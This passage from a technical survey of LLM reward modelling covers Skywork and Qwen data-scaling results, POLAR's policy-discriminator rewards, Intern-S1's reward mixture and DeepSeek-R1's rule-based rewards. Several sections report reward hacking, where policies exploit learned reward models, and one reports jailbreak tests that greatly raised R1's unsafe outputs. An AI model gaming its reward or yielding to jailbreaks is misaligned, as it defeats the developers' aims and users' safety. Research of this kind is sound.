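| V2, Qwen3 1.7B | 75.2 | 67.6 | 59.7 |
| V2, Qwen3 4B | 77.8 | 69.5 | 67.9 |
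| V2, Qwen3 8B | 79.3 | 70.6 | 70.1 |
| V2, Llama 3.2 1B | 72.3 | 66.6 | 57.8 |
| V2, Llama 3.2 3B | 77.1 | 69.1 | 67.8 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 85.8 | 77.3 | 86.5 |
| First Skywork series, Gemma 2 27B | 71.2 | 63.6 | 42.1 |
| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 70B | 73.8 | 64.2 | 54.0 |

The 1.7B model has a higher average score than INF-ORM, the earlier 70B leader, but scores well below it on RewardBench (90.3 against 95.1) and its successor, RewardBench 2 (68.3 against 76.5). Better data can therefore make up for being about 40 times smaller on many tests.

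Larger models still do better when the data stays the same. Both V2 families improve with each increase in size, including on Arena preferences and on resistance to style. However, the scores don't follow a simple law, as the Qwen3 models gain less with each step (4.3, 2.6 and 1.5 points), while the Llama models gain 8.7 points between 3B and 8B. At 8B, the Llama model leads the Qwen3 model by 6.5 points, more than Qwen3 gains between 1.7B and 8B, so the choice of base model can matter as much as its size. Skywork trained nothing above 8B because of the cost, so it is unknown how much a 70B model would gain from the same data.

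### Slow gains even from consistent labels

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the amount of training data affects which answers a reward model selects. They used a 70B reward model in place of human judgement to label up to 300,000 pairs, then trained reward models of 0.6B to 4B on these labels. Each trained model chose the best of up to 8,192 answers to a prompt, and the 70B model scored the chosen answers.

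The best score they could reach grew roughly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. √(ln M) rises from 2.53 at 600 comparisons to 3.55 at 300,000. A further fiftyfold increase, to 15 million, would raise it only to 4.06, so the best score would improve only modestly if the pattern continued.

Their theory treats training as a choice among answers whose quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The average gain in quality then has an upper limit:

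gain ≤ σ·√(2·min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here K limits how far the policy may move from its starting point (measured as KL divergence), and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons can cover at most 2M answers, and the expected best of n random answers grows only as about √(2 ln n). The formula implies that a developer who lets the policy move further without collecting more preferences will eventually gain nothing and risk reward hacking.

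For the 0.6B model, a plain logarithm fits the data almost equally well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the exact form is uncertain. Growth in proportion to M or √M fits much worse. The pattern persisted when random noise changed a third of the labels, but the experiment did not test labels with a shared bias, such as one towards longer answers.

### Why votes scaled and pooled datasets did not

Qwen's and Skywork's results conflict less than they appear to, because their uncurated data was so different. Qwen's researchers chose StackExchange after comparing three forums. The site moderates its content, and many readers vote on the answers. Skywork combined many datasets that were labelled in different ways.

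Qwen's filtering experiment supports this explanation. The researchers removed pairs in which an existing 72B reward model disagreed with the votes, then trained 7B models on the rest. The RewardBench score rose from 69.0 to 85.4 for Quora but only from 84.4 to 84.9 for StackExchange. Votes from StackExchange therefore worked without heavy curation, but its data is unusually clean and the result may not hold for other forums.

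Model size may explain much of the remaining difference. When the Qwen researchers increased a 7B model's training data from 800,000 to 2 million StackExchange pairs, its average score on five benchmarks rose only from 71.7 to 72.4. Skywork's curve for uncurated data was about as flat. The clear gains on objective tests came with the 72B model, which is far larger than any model Skywork trained.

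The Qwen researchers reported objective and subjective tests separately, while Skywork's curves show one average, in which gains on one kind of test can hide losses on another. Liu and colleagues at Skywork see their result as partly in line with *WorldPM*.

Skywork and the Qwen researchers disagree about how to handle pairs that a filter rejects. A 7B model trained only on StackExchange pairs that the filter had narrowly rejected scored 20.3% on RewardBench, so reversing its choices would give 79.7%. Skywork swapped the labels on such pairs and used them. The Qwen researchers concluded that filtering mainly makes the data reflect the filtering model's preferences, and they left the original votes unchanged.

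Their experiment cannot show whether the votes were wrong. Even if the votes were random, selecting the pairs where the reward model disagrees with them would produce a dataset that teaches the opposite of the model's judgements. Skywork has somewhat better grounds for swapping, since people agreed with most of the reversals they checked.

A pair's value may also depend on what the reward model is for. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) kept every pair but learned a weight for each, giving more weight to pairs that reduced the loss on a small, trusted target set. With 155,000 Arena comparisons and a target set of science, mathematics and coding preferences, the method cut the loss on new target pairs by 15% compared with equal weights. It also did better than methods that kept only the most useful pairs. These results suggest that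 sorting pairs into good and bad discards information, because a pair that is useless for one purpose may help with another. However, most of the experiments used a 0.5B model, and the method needs several thousand good target pairs.

To separate the explanations, someone could train 8B and 70B models from one family on StackExchange votes and on Skywork's pool, with and without curation, using 1, 4 and 15 million pairs. That makes 24 runs, and results on objective and subjective tests should be reported separately for each. If the uncurated pool helped the 70B models but not the 8B ones, model size would explain most of the difference. If uncurated votes helped at both sizes and the uncurated pool helped at neither, the data source would explain most of it. Outsiders could run the StackExchange half, but the other half would need Skywork's unreleased data.

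## Training a reward model to tell policies apart: POLAR

Every training pair in Qwen's and Skywork's experiments needed a preference, either a forum vote or an annotator's label. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University introduced POLAR (policy discriminative learning), a reward model trained mostly without preference data. They presented the paper, *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, at the NeurIPS conference that year.

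POLAR first learns to recognise whether two texts came from the same language model. In reinforcement learning, it compares the policy's answer with a reference answer and gives a higher score the more the two seem to come from the same source.

### From a target policy to a reward

With the usual penalty for drifting away from the initial policy, π_init, every reward function r has exactly one best policy, π*, which gives an answer the probability

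π*(answer) = π_init(answer) · e^(r/β) / Z

where β is the strength of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r = β · log(π*(answer) / π_init(answer)) + constant

A developer who knows exactly how the finished policy should behave therefore also knows the reward. If an answer has a probability of 10% under the target policy and 1% under the initial policy, its reward is 2.3β higher than that of an answer equally likely under both.

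POLAR concludes that a reward model can measure the difference between two policies instead of judging answers by a fixed standard. The formula works for any target policy, including one that writes rude or false answers, so the developer has to choose a good one. It also requires the target's probability for every answer, which is unavailable if the target is, for example, a careful human writer, so POLAR has to estimate closeness to the target from a single sample of the target's writing.

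### Pretraining without preferences

Each pretraining example takes four steps:

1. The researchers take the opening of a text from an ordinary pretraining corpus, between 1 and 1,024 tokens long.
2. They pick two language models at random. Model A writes two continuations, a₁ and a₂, and model B writes one, b.
3. The reward model reads the opening with a₁ as the reference and scores the other two continuations against it.
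4. Training lowers the loss −log σ(r(a₁, a₂) − r(a₁, b)).

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with shared authorship in place of preference.

Suppose there are only two models, and the opening is "The best way to cook rice is". Model A recommends a rice cooker 80% of the time and model B does so 30% of the time. Otherwise, they recommend a saucepan. If the reference recommends a rice cooker, the probability that A wrote it is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3) = 0.73. The model that wrote the reference then writes a second text, and the other model writes one for comparison. The probability that the second text recommends a rice cooker and the other model's text a saucepan is 0.424, and the probability of the reverse is 0.196. In the remaining cases both texts recommend the same method, so they get equal scores.

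The loss is lowest when the scores for the two methods differ by the logarithm of the ratio between these two probabilities. When the reference recommends a rice cooker, a rice-cooker text therefore scores log(0.424/0.196) = 0.77 higher than a saucepan text. When it recommends a saucepan, the saucepan text scores 0.96 higher, and neither difference depends on which method cooks better rice.

The ideal score depends on whatever distinguishes the model that wrote a response from other models. A habit of opening with "Certainly!" may identify a model as reliably as its accuracy does, so pretraining alone does not train POLAR to give accuracy more weight than such habits.

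According to *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, the pool contained 53 base models, 53 chat models and 78 intermediate checkpoints of InternLM3-8B. Together they generated 3.6 trillion tokens. About 99% of these came from base models and checkpoints continuing ordinary text, so POLAR was trained on few answers to instructions at this stage.

The researchers trained a 1.8B model on 0.94 trillion tokens and a 7B model on all 3.6 trillion, starting both from InternLM2.5 models. Pretraining the 7B model took 175 hours on 912 Nvidia H800 processors, or about 160,000 processor-hours, not counting the computation needed to generate the text.

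### Adding human rankings

For fine-tuning, company staff ranked three answers to each of 150,000 prompts. The best answer serves as the reference, and the loss trains POLAR to score the second-best answer above the worst:

loss = −log σ(r(best, second) − r(best, worst))

Most prompts came from public preference datasets that already had two answers. The researchers added a third from GPT-4o, OpenAI o1, DeepSeek-R1 or DeepSeek-V3. (Their description of the method instead has all three answers coming from one model.)

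The second-best answer may not resemble the best one. If the best birthday poem is a funny rhyme, the second-best may be moving free verse and the worst a clumsy rhyme. Training on this ranking teaches POLAR to treat the free verse as closer to the reference than the clumsy rhyme is, so closeness depends less on whether two answers come from the same policy and more on whether they are similarly good.

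The team prepared 1.25 million prompts for reinforcement learning. One of the same four models, chosen at random for each prompt, wrote the reference answer, and no human annotators took part. POLAR's only information about the target policy on each prompt is therefore one unchecked answer from a strong model.

### Preference accuracy

The researchers tested POLAR mainly on RMB, using the top-ranked answer to each question as the reference. The reward model had to prefer the second-ranked answer to the third. They gave the existing reward models the same test both without the reference and with it in the prompt. The table shows the better of the two results for each of these baselines:

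| Task | POLAR 1.8B | POLAR 7B | InternLM2 20B | Skywork 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 74.2 | 77.7 | 66.8 | 76.1 |
| Language-processing tasks | 68.5 | 71.3 | 70.6 | 71.3 |
| Multilingual | 80.8 | 80.0 | 69.2 | 76.9 |
| Chat | 75.1 | 79.1 | 69.5 | 72.3 |
| Brainstorming | 74.8 | 72.3 | 74.8 | 73.6 |
| Role play | 70.6 | 67.7 | 75.0 | 70.6 |
| Science and mathematics | 79.8 | 81.0 | 60.7 | 54.8 |
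| Following instructions | 73.1 | 65.4 | 69.2 | 73.1 |
| Question answering | 80.3 | 80.3 | 56.3 | 62.0 |
| Creative writing | 85.5 | 85.5 | 60.5 | 60.5 |
| Coding | 65.8 | 68.4 | 63.2 | 68.4 |
| Reasoning | 69.2 | 69.2 | 53.9 | 53.9 |
| Overall average | 74.0 | 76.3 | 66.7 | 72.4 |

POLAR 7B leads Skywork's 27B model by 3.9 points overall, much less than the paper's headline comparisons suggest. The abstract reports an improvement from 54.8% to 81.0% on science and mathematics, but InternLM2's 20B model reached 60.7% when given the reference. POLAR 7B averaged 5.8 points more than the 72B WorldPM model. Some categories seem to be very small. Almost all the reasoning scores are multiples of one thirteenth, so a single question may be worth nearly eight points.

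Giving the baselines the reference lowered their overall accuracy by about two points, but this is weak evidence about the value of a reference because these models weren't trained to use one. The researchers also ran a simpler, more informative comparison, scoring each answer only by how similar its text was to the reference. They measured similarity with an OpenAI embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers. This method was 65.5% accurate overall, 72.9% on science and mathematics and 78.1% on creative writing. It beat both large reward models in the two categories that the abstract highlights, so much of POLAR's lead there probably comes from having the reference.

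Before fine-tuning on human rankings, POLAR 1.8B scored 66.3% overall, about what InternLM2's 20B reward model scored without the reference. Because this version had not been trained on human rankings, the result is some of the researchers' best evidence that closeness to a good author carries information about quality, although they regard it as a failure to achieve meaningful performance.

### Results in reinforcement learning

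The researchers then used PPO to train four policies with each reward model and tested them on 20 benchmarks. These are the averages:

| Policy | Before | WorldPM 72B | POLAR 1.8B | POLAR 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3 8B | 56.49 | 60.49 | 62.60 | 63.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.36 | 49.64 | 52.71 | 56.33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.95 | 58.83 | 60.35 | 60.90 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64.49 | 67.15 | 68.55 | 70.47 |

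For every policy, WorldPM was the best of the other reward models, and even the small POLAR model beat it. The gains with POLAR 7B were largest in chat. Qwen2.5 32B rose from 37.3 to 78.9 on AlpacaEval but only from 83.4 to 84.8 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Llama lost ten points on MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories.

As with InternLM2, some of the chat gains may reflect a style that the graders score highly, especially since the references came from models such as GPT-4o.

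The references alone do not explain the results. When the team fine-tuned three of the policies directly on the same references, the two smaller ones fell slightly below their starting averages and Qwen2.5 32B gained only 1.3 points. With POLAR, the same three policies gained six to seven points.

To test the contributions of the reference and of pretraining, the researchers trained more reward models on the same human rankings. The last two columns show the average for InternLM3 8B after reinforcement learning, compared with 56.49 before:

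| Reward model | Accuracy, 1.8B | Accuracy, 7B | Policy, 1.8B | Policy, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining, no reference | 63.3 | 70.8 | 57.60 | 59.73 |
| Reference only | 72.6 | 76.5 | 59.45 | 60.76 |
| Reference and POLAR pretraining | 74.0 | 76.3 | 62.60 | 63.18 |

The reference accounts for most of the gain in preference accuracy. At 7B, pretraining did not improve accuracy, but it raised the policy's average benchmark score by 2.4 points. Scores rose by 6.2 points on chat and 5.0 on instruction following, while no other group of benchmarks gained more than 1.4. Pretraining may have helped because POLAR had seen text from 184 models and checkpoints, including partly trained ones, and could therefore score unusual answers from a changing policy more reliably. The researchers did not test this explanation, and they ran the ablation with only one policy.

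The experiments also lack a strong baseline able to use a reference. Qwen3's training, for example, used a chat model to compare answers with references. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) describes an even simpler reward for open-ended tasks, using the translation metric BLEU to measure the overlap in wording between answer and reference. Without such comparisons, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement requires POLAR's compute-intensive pretraining.

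POLAR's claimed saving in human labels is also doubtful. The paper lists 40 million labelled samples for Skywork's 8B model, compared with POLAR's 150,000, but that is the size of the collection behind Skywork's second series. The Skywork models in these experiments belong to the first series, which used about 80,000 pairs.

### The fitted power laws

The team fitted two power laws to the pretraining loss of five models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters:

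L = 0.9 · N^(−0.0425)  and  L = 2.4 · C^(−0.0342)

Here N is the number of parameters and C the training compute. The fits are close, with R² values of 0.989 and 0.991. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 2.9%, and doubling the compute by about 2.3%. The predicted loss falls from 0.42 at 50 million parameters to 0.37 at 1 billion. Random guessing would give 0.69.

These laws describe how well a model recognises authorship. Their smooth curves therefore do not contradict WorldPM, which found that loss on tests of subjective preference did not improve steadily with scale. The effect on policies can be compared at only two model sizes. Moving from POLAR 1.8B to 7B added about half a point for two policies, 1.9 points for Qwen2.5 32B and 3.6 for Llama. The 7B model also had almost four times as much pretraining data, so the gain cannot be attributed to size alone.

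### When a good answer differs from the reference

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* gives POLAR 7B's scores for eight answers to the question "How many r's are in 'strawberry'?" The reference answer is one sentence with the correct number, three.

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 0.69 |
| Short paraphrase with the correct number | −1.34 |
| Lists the letters, counts three, answers three | −6.48 |
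| Lists the letters, counts two, answers three | −9.29 |
| Reference's wording, but answers two | −9.52 |
| Lists the letters, counts three, answers two | −9.56 |
| Short paraphrase, but answers two | −9.93 |
| Lists the letters, counts two, answers two | −10.94 |

The order is sensible. POLAR even ranks the answer with correct working above the one that reaches the right number through a miscount. But the fully correct answer that lists the letters scores 5.1 points below the short paraphrase and only 2.8 points above the answer with the miscount. Someone who wants to see the working would rank these answers differently.

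In the paper's other example, the prompt asks for a witty one-sentence summary of the novel *Dune*. A good joke unlike the reference scored −6.92, and a near-copy of the reference with wizards added to the plot scored −7.71. POLAR evidently measures more than shared wording, but the good joke scored only 0.8 points above the flawed near-copy and 7.4 below an exact copy of the reference. Both examples may not be typical, because the researchers selected them.

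A poor reference could do more damage. If it gave the number of r's as two, the correct answers would probably lose their advantage. The researchers report no experiment with faulty references, though they could replace a known share of the references with wrong answers and measure how much the policy worsens. The problem should grow as policies improve, because a policy that is better than the source of its references would lose reward for its better answers.

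The researchers suggest using several references per prompt, which would allow for a wider range of good answers but cost more. They also mention, without giving figures, early trials in which correct answers scored higher even when the reference came from a different prompt with similar reasoning. If this result holds, POLAR depends less on matching wording than the strawberry scores suggest.

Later work raises doubts about how long such a reward remains reliable. *Echo-N1* (2025) trained a policy with WorldPM, rewarding it by the probability that its answer beats a fixed reference. Reward hacking began after about 4,000 samples, compared with 3,000 when WorldPM's raw score was the reward. If the probability comes from the usual Bradley–Terry formula, the reference only shifts the scores for each prompt, and the sigmoid limits their range without changing the order of the answers. The delay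 may therefore come from the limited range, and it does not show that POLAR's direct comparison of the two texts would resist hacking.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) trains a discriminator to separate a policy's answers from demonstrations and rewards answers that resemble the demonstrations. A discriminator fitted only to the initial policy may keep rewarding features that no longer separate the two, such as concrete examples, which may be common in demonstrations but stop being distinctive once the policy adds one to every answer. The paper's method, PARED, therefore keeps refitting the discriminator as the policy changes, whereas POLAR stays fixed during reinforcement learning. POLAR's varied pretraining may make it less dependent on how the initial policy writes, but a policy could still learn to imitate superficial features of the references.

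### POLAR in Intern-S1's mixture of rewards

Shanghai AI Laboratory limited POLAR to open-ended chat when it trained its scientific model Intern-S1, released a month after POLAR. The Mixture-of-Rewards framework in *Intern-S1* covers more than 1,000 tasks in a single reinforcement-learning run:

| Tasks | Source of the reward |
|---|---|
| Generated puzzles and science problems | Automatic checks from the InternBootcamp framework |
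| Exact instructions | Automatic checks |
| Mathematics, science, charts and documents | CompassVerifier and rules, giving right or wrong |
| Open-ended chat | POLAR 7B with a reference answer |

CompassVerifier is a small language model trained as a verifier. For chat, a randomly chosen leading model again wrote each reference. POLAR scored only the final answer, and its input excluded the reasoning before it.

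The team first trained on each domain separately to measure how difficult its tasks were and how fast the policy learned them, then used the results to set the proportions of the mixture. For tasks with checkable answers, it also dropped any group of eight answers that were all correct or all incorrect.

POLAR's scores are on a different scale from a right-or-wrong reward. The team therefore labelled an answer positive if its advantage was above zero and negative otherwise. Training makes the positive answers more likely, as in supervised fine-tuning, and the negative ones less likely.

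There are eight strawberry answers, the same number that Intern-S1's policy wrote for each prompt. If an answer's advantage is its difference from the group's mean, which here is −7.05, only the three answers with no mistakes have positive advantages. But if the policy improved until it produced only those three kinds of answer, in equal numbers, the mean would rise to −2.38 and the correct answer that lists the letters would have a negative advantage. Training would then discourage the policy from showing its working because the reference happened to be brief. A correctness check would give all of these answers the same reward, and the team would drop the group.

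Limiting POLAR to chat keeps this problem from affecting tasks with checkable answers. It is unknown how much POLAR improved Intern-S1's chat, because the report's evaluation covers general and scientific reasoning and does not compare POLAR with another reward for open-ended prompts.

The laboratory's later models cover a wider range of tasks. *Intern-S1-Pro* describes a model four times the size of Intern-S1 that handles more than 100 specialised scientific tasks. The model card for *Intern S2 Preview 397B* reports joint reinforcement learning on scientific tasks from more than 20 domains, as well as agent training in isolated software environments. It is unclear whether POLAR still scores open-ended chat for either model.

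## Why DeepSeek-R1 rewards reasoning by rules

Half a year before Intern-S1, DeepSeek had also used correctness checks to reward R1's reasoning and used learned reward models for open-ended tasks. This was a change from 2024, when it trained its mathematics and programming models with learned reward models even on problems where a program could check the answer.

### Learned rewards before R1

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO and used it to train a 7B policy on about 144,000 mathematics questions. A reward model built on the same base model scored 64 answers to each question. Its training labels came from a rule that checked whether the final answer was correct, so DeepSeek could have used that rule as the reward. But a learned score can also rank correct answers against each other, as in Qwen2.5-Math.

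The researchers also tried rewarding each step of a solution. They normalised the step rewards and set each token's advantage to the sum of the rewards for its own step and all later ones. If three steps have normalised rewards of 0.5, −1 and 1, the tokens in the first step get an advantage of 0.5, those in the second get 0 and those in the third get 1. Rewarding each step worked better than giving one reward for the whole answer.

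Like InternLM2's team, the researchers updated the reward model as the policy improved, training it on the policy's latest answers mixed with 10% older data. They ran two rounds, and most of the benefit came from the first.

DeepSeekMath compared GRPO, using scores from a learned reward model, with a simpler method that trains the policy on its own correct answers, all weighted equally. GRPO did better. But GRPO also makes wrong answers less probable, which the simpler method doesn't do. GRPO would also make them less probable with a plain correctness check, so the experiment does not show that the policy needed a learned score.

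DeepSeek made a more direct comparison four months later, in *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024). It had about 40,000 mathematics and programming prompts, and every programming prompt came with test cases. A program can be given a reward of 1 if it passes all its tests and 0 otherwise. The team worried that some prompts had too few tests. For example, if a program should find the largest number in a list and every test list contains positive numbers, a program that starts its search from zero will pass, but it will wrongly return 0 for the list −3, −7.

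The team therefore trained a reward model on the test results and used its scores as the reward. On two in-house sets of problems from LeetCode, a site for practising programming, this clearly beat using the test results directly. A reward model can do better than its labels because it learns from many programs at once. If programs that start from zero often fail on other problems with better tests, the model may give this one a low score too.

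The gain may also come from GRPO groups in which every program fails, where the test results provide no training signal but a learned score still ranks the programs. The comparison doesn't separate this effect from better judgement of correctness, and it covers only programming.

By December 2024, DeepSeek had gone back to direct checks. For DeepSeek-V3, the general model on which R1 builds, it used rules wherever it could because they are hard to exploit. For example, it checked solutions to LeetCode problems with a compiler and test cases. Elsewhere it used a reward model, which judged whether the policy's answer matched a known free-form answer or, for tasks such as creative writing, judged the policy's answer without a reference. DeepSeek included the reasoning behind each score in the reward model's training data to make the model harder to exploit, and developed this idea further in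 its later judges.

Better test cases may explain part of the return to direct checks. While preparing data for R1, the team collected 7,655 problems from the contest sites Codeforces and AtCoder, whose original tests are not public. It had an earlier DeepSeek model write programs that generate test inputs. It then removed tests that gave wrong results for correct submissions and selected tests that exposed incorrect submissions. This addressed the weakness that had led the Coder-V2 team to train a reward model.

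### Two rules for R1-Zero

DeepSeek first tested rule-based rewards on R1-Zero, which it trained from V3's pretrained base model without any SFT. The prompt asked the model to reason first and then answer. The reward was the sum of two parts with equal weight:

reward = accuracy reward + format reward

The format reward requires the policy to put its reasoning between designated tags, which a program can check without reading the reasoning. The accuracy reward depends on the kind of problem. *DeepSeek-R1* lists these sets of reasoning prompts:

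| Problems | Prompts | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Final answer matches the reference |
| Programming contests | 17,000 | Program passes hidden test cases |
| Bug fixing | 8,000 | Corrected code passes unit tests |
| Science, multiple choice | 22,000 | Chosen option is correct |
| Logic and puzzles | 15,000 | Automatic check of the option or result |

In mathematics, an answer earns 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine automatically.

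These prompts total 88,000, but the reported length of R1-Zero's training implies about 208,000. The run used 32 different questions in each of 10,400 steps and went through the data 1.6 times. R1-Zero may therefore have used more data than the list shows.

Suppose the format reward is also 1 or 0. A right answer with the tags then earns 2, a wrong answer without them earns 0, and an answer that meets only one requirement earns 1. In a group of four, with one answer of each kind, the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Early in training, a right answer without the tags earns the same reward as a wrong answer with them. Once the policy always uses the tags, every answer earns the same format reward, so the GRPO advantages depend only on accuracy.

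Neither rule specifies how to reason. The team chose this because they hypothesized that human examples of reasoning would keep the policy from finding better methods of its own.

### Results on AIME

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American secondary-school students. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. On the hardest MATH problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

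The answers also became much longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, as the policy increasingly rechecked its work. It was not rewarded for this directly, but longer and more careful solutions were presumably right more often, so training reinforced them.

However, the team also doubled the maximum answer length during the run, from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and both accuracy and answer length jumped. The model's use of "wait" rose sharply after about step 8,000, so the longer limit may have contributed to that too.

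Another possible explanation for R1-Zero's gain is that its base model had already seen this style of reasoning. DeepSeek acknowledges that its pretraining data contained web pages with many answers from OpenAI models. To test this explanation, the team trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After about 10,000 updates, it solved 22.3% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 7.9% for Qwen's instruction-tuned version. On AIME 2025, published after the model's release, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. Exposure to another model's long solutions is therefore not necessary for a large gain, though it may have increased R1-Zero's.

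The base model still has to solve some problems by itself. If a policy solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, there is only a 15% chance that a group of 16 answers contains a right one. The other 85% of groups provide no signal about correctness. DeepSeek's early attempts with a 7B and a 16B model brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and their longer answers tended to become repetitive. (Qwen2-Math-7B may have succeeded because of its pretraining on mathematics.)

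Even for a 32B model, reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards alone worked less well than supervised fine-tuning on R1's answers. Qwen2.5-32B scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, while the same base model scored 72.6% after the fine-tuning. Rule-based rewards may therefore be most useful for training one very strong model whose answers can then train smaller ones, as Qwen also found with Qwen3.

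It is less clear whether R1-Zero learned to solve new problems through training with rule-based rewards or became more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. In DeepSeekMath, reinforcement learning made the most common of several answers correct more often, but did not raise the chance that at least one of them was correct. Running the same test on R1-Zero and its base model would help to settle the question.

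### Two reasons for refusing neural rewards

DeepSeek gives two reasons for not using neural reward models on reasoning tasks. First, it observed that policies exploit such models during large-scale reinforcement learning. In another version of the report, quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the team wrote more cautiously that a neural reward model "may suffer from reward hacking". Second, keeping a reward model up to date takes a lot of computation and complicates training.

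Both problems grow with the size of the run. In DeepSeekMath, answers had at most 1,024 tokens, and the researchers could retrain a 7B reward model between rounds. R1-Zero's answers could be 64 times as long. R1's helpfulness reward model has the same architecture as R1, with 671 billion parameters, and repeatedly retraining a model that large would have taken a lot of compute. Rule-based checks use no GPU memory. They can be slow, but DeepSeek ran them while other parts of the system were working.

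DeepSeek made little use of reinforcement learning for software engineering because testing a change to a large program takes a long time. As a result, R1 improved only modestly over V3, from 42.0% to 49.2%, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues.

DeepSeek considers language models reliable for comparing a short answer with a known solution, but it rejected models that score reasoning without a reference, including those that score its steps. Between R1's two stages of reinforcement learning, the team collected about 600,000 correct reasoning examples for SFT. Rules could not check every answer, so for some problems V3 compared the answer with the reference, wrote an analysis and labelled the answer correct or incorrect.

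### A reward for staying in one language

R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. Since the accuracy reward depended only on the final answer, the policy had no reason to stick to one language. For R1, the team added a third rule, a language-consistency reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

If 180 of 200 words are in the target language, the reward is 0.9. The team added this reward to the others for both reasoning and general prompts.

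A right answer normally still outscores a wrong one, because the language reward can't exceed 1. But when all the answers in a group are right and correctly formatted, they differ only in their language reward. If four such answers have language rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0.96, GRPO gives the last one an advantage of −1.73, even though only 4% of its words are in another language. A wrong answer among three right ones would get the same advantage.

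DeepSeek tested the language consistency reward on a 7B Qwen model that had been trained to imitate R1. Language consistency gradually declined during reinforcement learning without the reward, but stayed stable when it was used. The reward left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered programming scores. Programming scores may have fallen because programming uses many English terms, which could count against reasoning in Chinese, but the experiment did not test this. DeepSeek accepted the lower programming scores because people find the output easier to read.

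The loss in performance may be different for R1 itself, since it is far larger than the model in the experiment. R1 scores lower than R1-Zero on some reasoning tests, with 71.5% against 75.8% on the science test GPQA Diamond and 78.8% against 88.1% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad. Any of the changes between the two models, including SFT, could explain these differences.

### Learned rewards for helpfulness and safety

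Rules alone did not produce a good general assistant. R1-Zero won only 24.7% of comparisons on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval, and it followed exact instructions poorly. The team therefore trained R1 from V3's base model in four stages, starting with SFT on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, followed by rule-based reinforcement learning. The third stage was SFT on the 600,000 reasoning examples and about 200,000 others. The final stage was reinforcement learning that used rules to reward reasoning and two neural reward models for general prompts.

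The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 preference pairs, none of them about reasoning problems. V3 supplied the labels, although DeepSeek says its general reward models capture human preferences. For each pair, V3 wrote its own answer to the prompt, then compared the two answers in the pair and chose one of five verdicts, ranging from the first being much better to the second being much better. It did this four times, with the answers in random order because language models tend to favour a particular position. The team averaged the results and kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1.

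Repeated judgements probably made the labels more accurate. On RewardBench, V3's score rose from 87.0 to 89.6 when DeepSeek combined six of its judgements. But randomising the order of the answers doesn't fully remove the effect of position. If the team drew each order independently, the same answer came first all four times in about one pair in eight. Judging each pair twice in each order would have avoided this.

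Keeping only clear preferences also removes doubtful labels, but it leaves the reward model few close comparisons to train on. Close comparisons become more common as the policy improves and its answers become more alike, and GRPO magnifies the small differences between the answers' scores.

DeepSeek trained the safety model on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labelled safe or unsafe. The model scores each answer separately instead of comparing two. In Skywork's comparison of loss functions, scoring answers separately also worked best for safety.

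The helpfulness model scores only the final answer, so that it interferes less with the reasoning. The safety model scores the reasoning too, because harmful content can appear there. DeepSeek trained both models on texts of up to 8,192 tokens, but R1's outputs in reinforcement learning could be about four times as long, so the safety model may be less reliable on the longest ones.

Each general prompt belongs to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, and only that set's reward model scores the answer. As with InternLM2's system prompts, the category determines which aim takes priority when the two conflict.

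The table shows how scores changed over the four stages:

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | First SFT | Rule-based RL | Second SFT | Final RL (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

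The rule-based stage raised the AIME score by 15 points but had little effect on chat, and the Arena-Hard score fell. In the final stage, AlpacaEval rose by 25.5 points and Arena-Hard by 16.7. The helpfulness model probably accounts for most of these gains, although the final stage also included more training on reasoning.

The Arena-Hard gain is hard to interpret because V3 labelled the preference pairs using that benchmark's judging instructions. The policy may have learned to write answers that score well under those instructions. Human votes on Chatbot Arena are better evidence. A week after its release, R1 tied for first place there with models from OpenAI and Google, in a ranking that corrects for answer style.

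The safety results are weaker. In DeepSeek's test, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) raised R1's share of unsafe answers from 25.2% to 85.9%, but V3's only from 17.6% to 36.4%. R1 had trained on just 12,000 safety prompts, and only late in training. DeepSeek relies on a separate risk-control system to block harmful output in its own service, but people who run the open weights don't get that protection.

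### Rising reward, falling Codeforces scores

DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. Its evidence is a single graph from a run with the helpfulness reward model, which shows the reward rising while performance on Codeforces problems falls.

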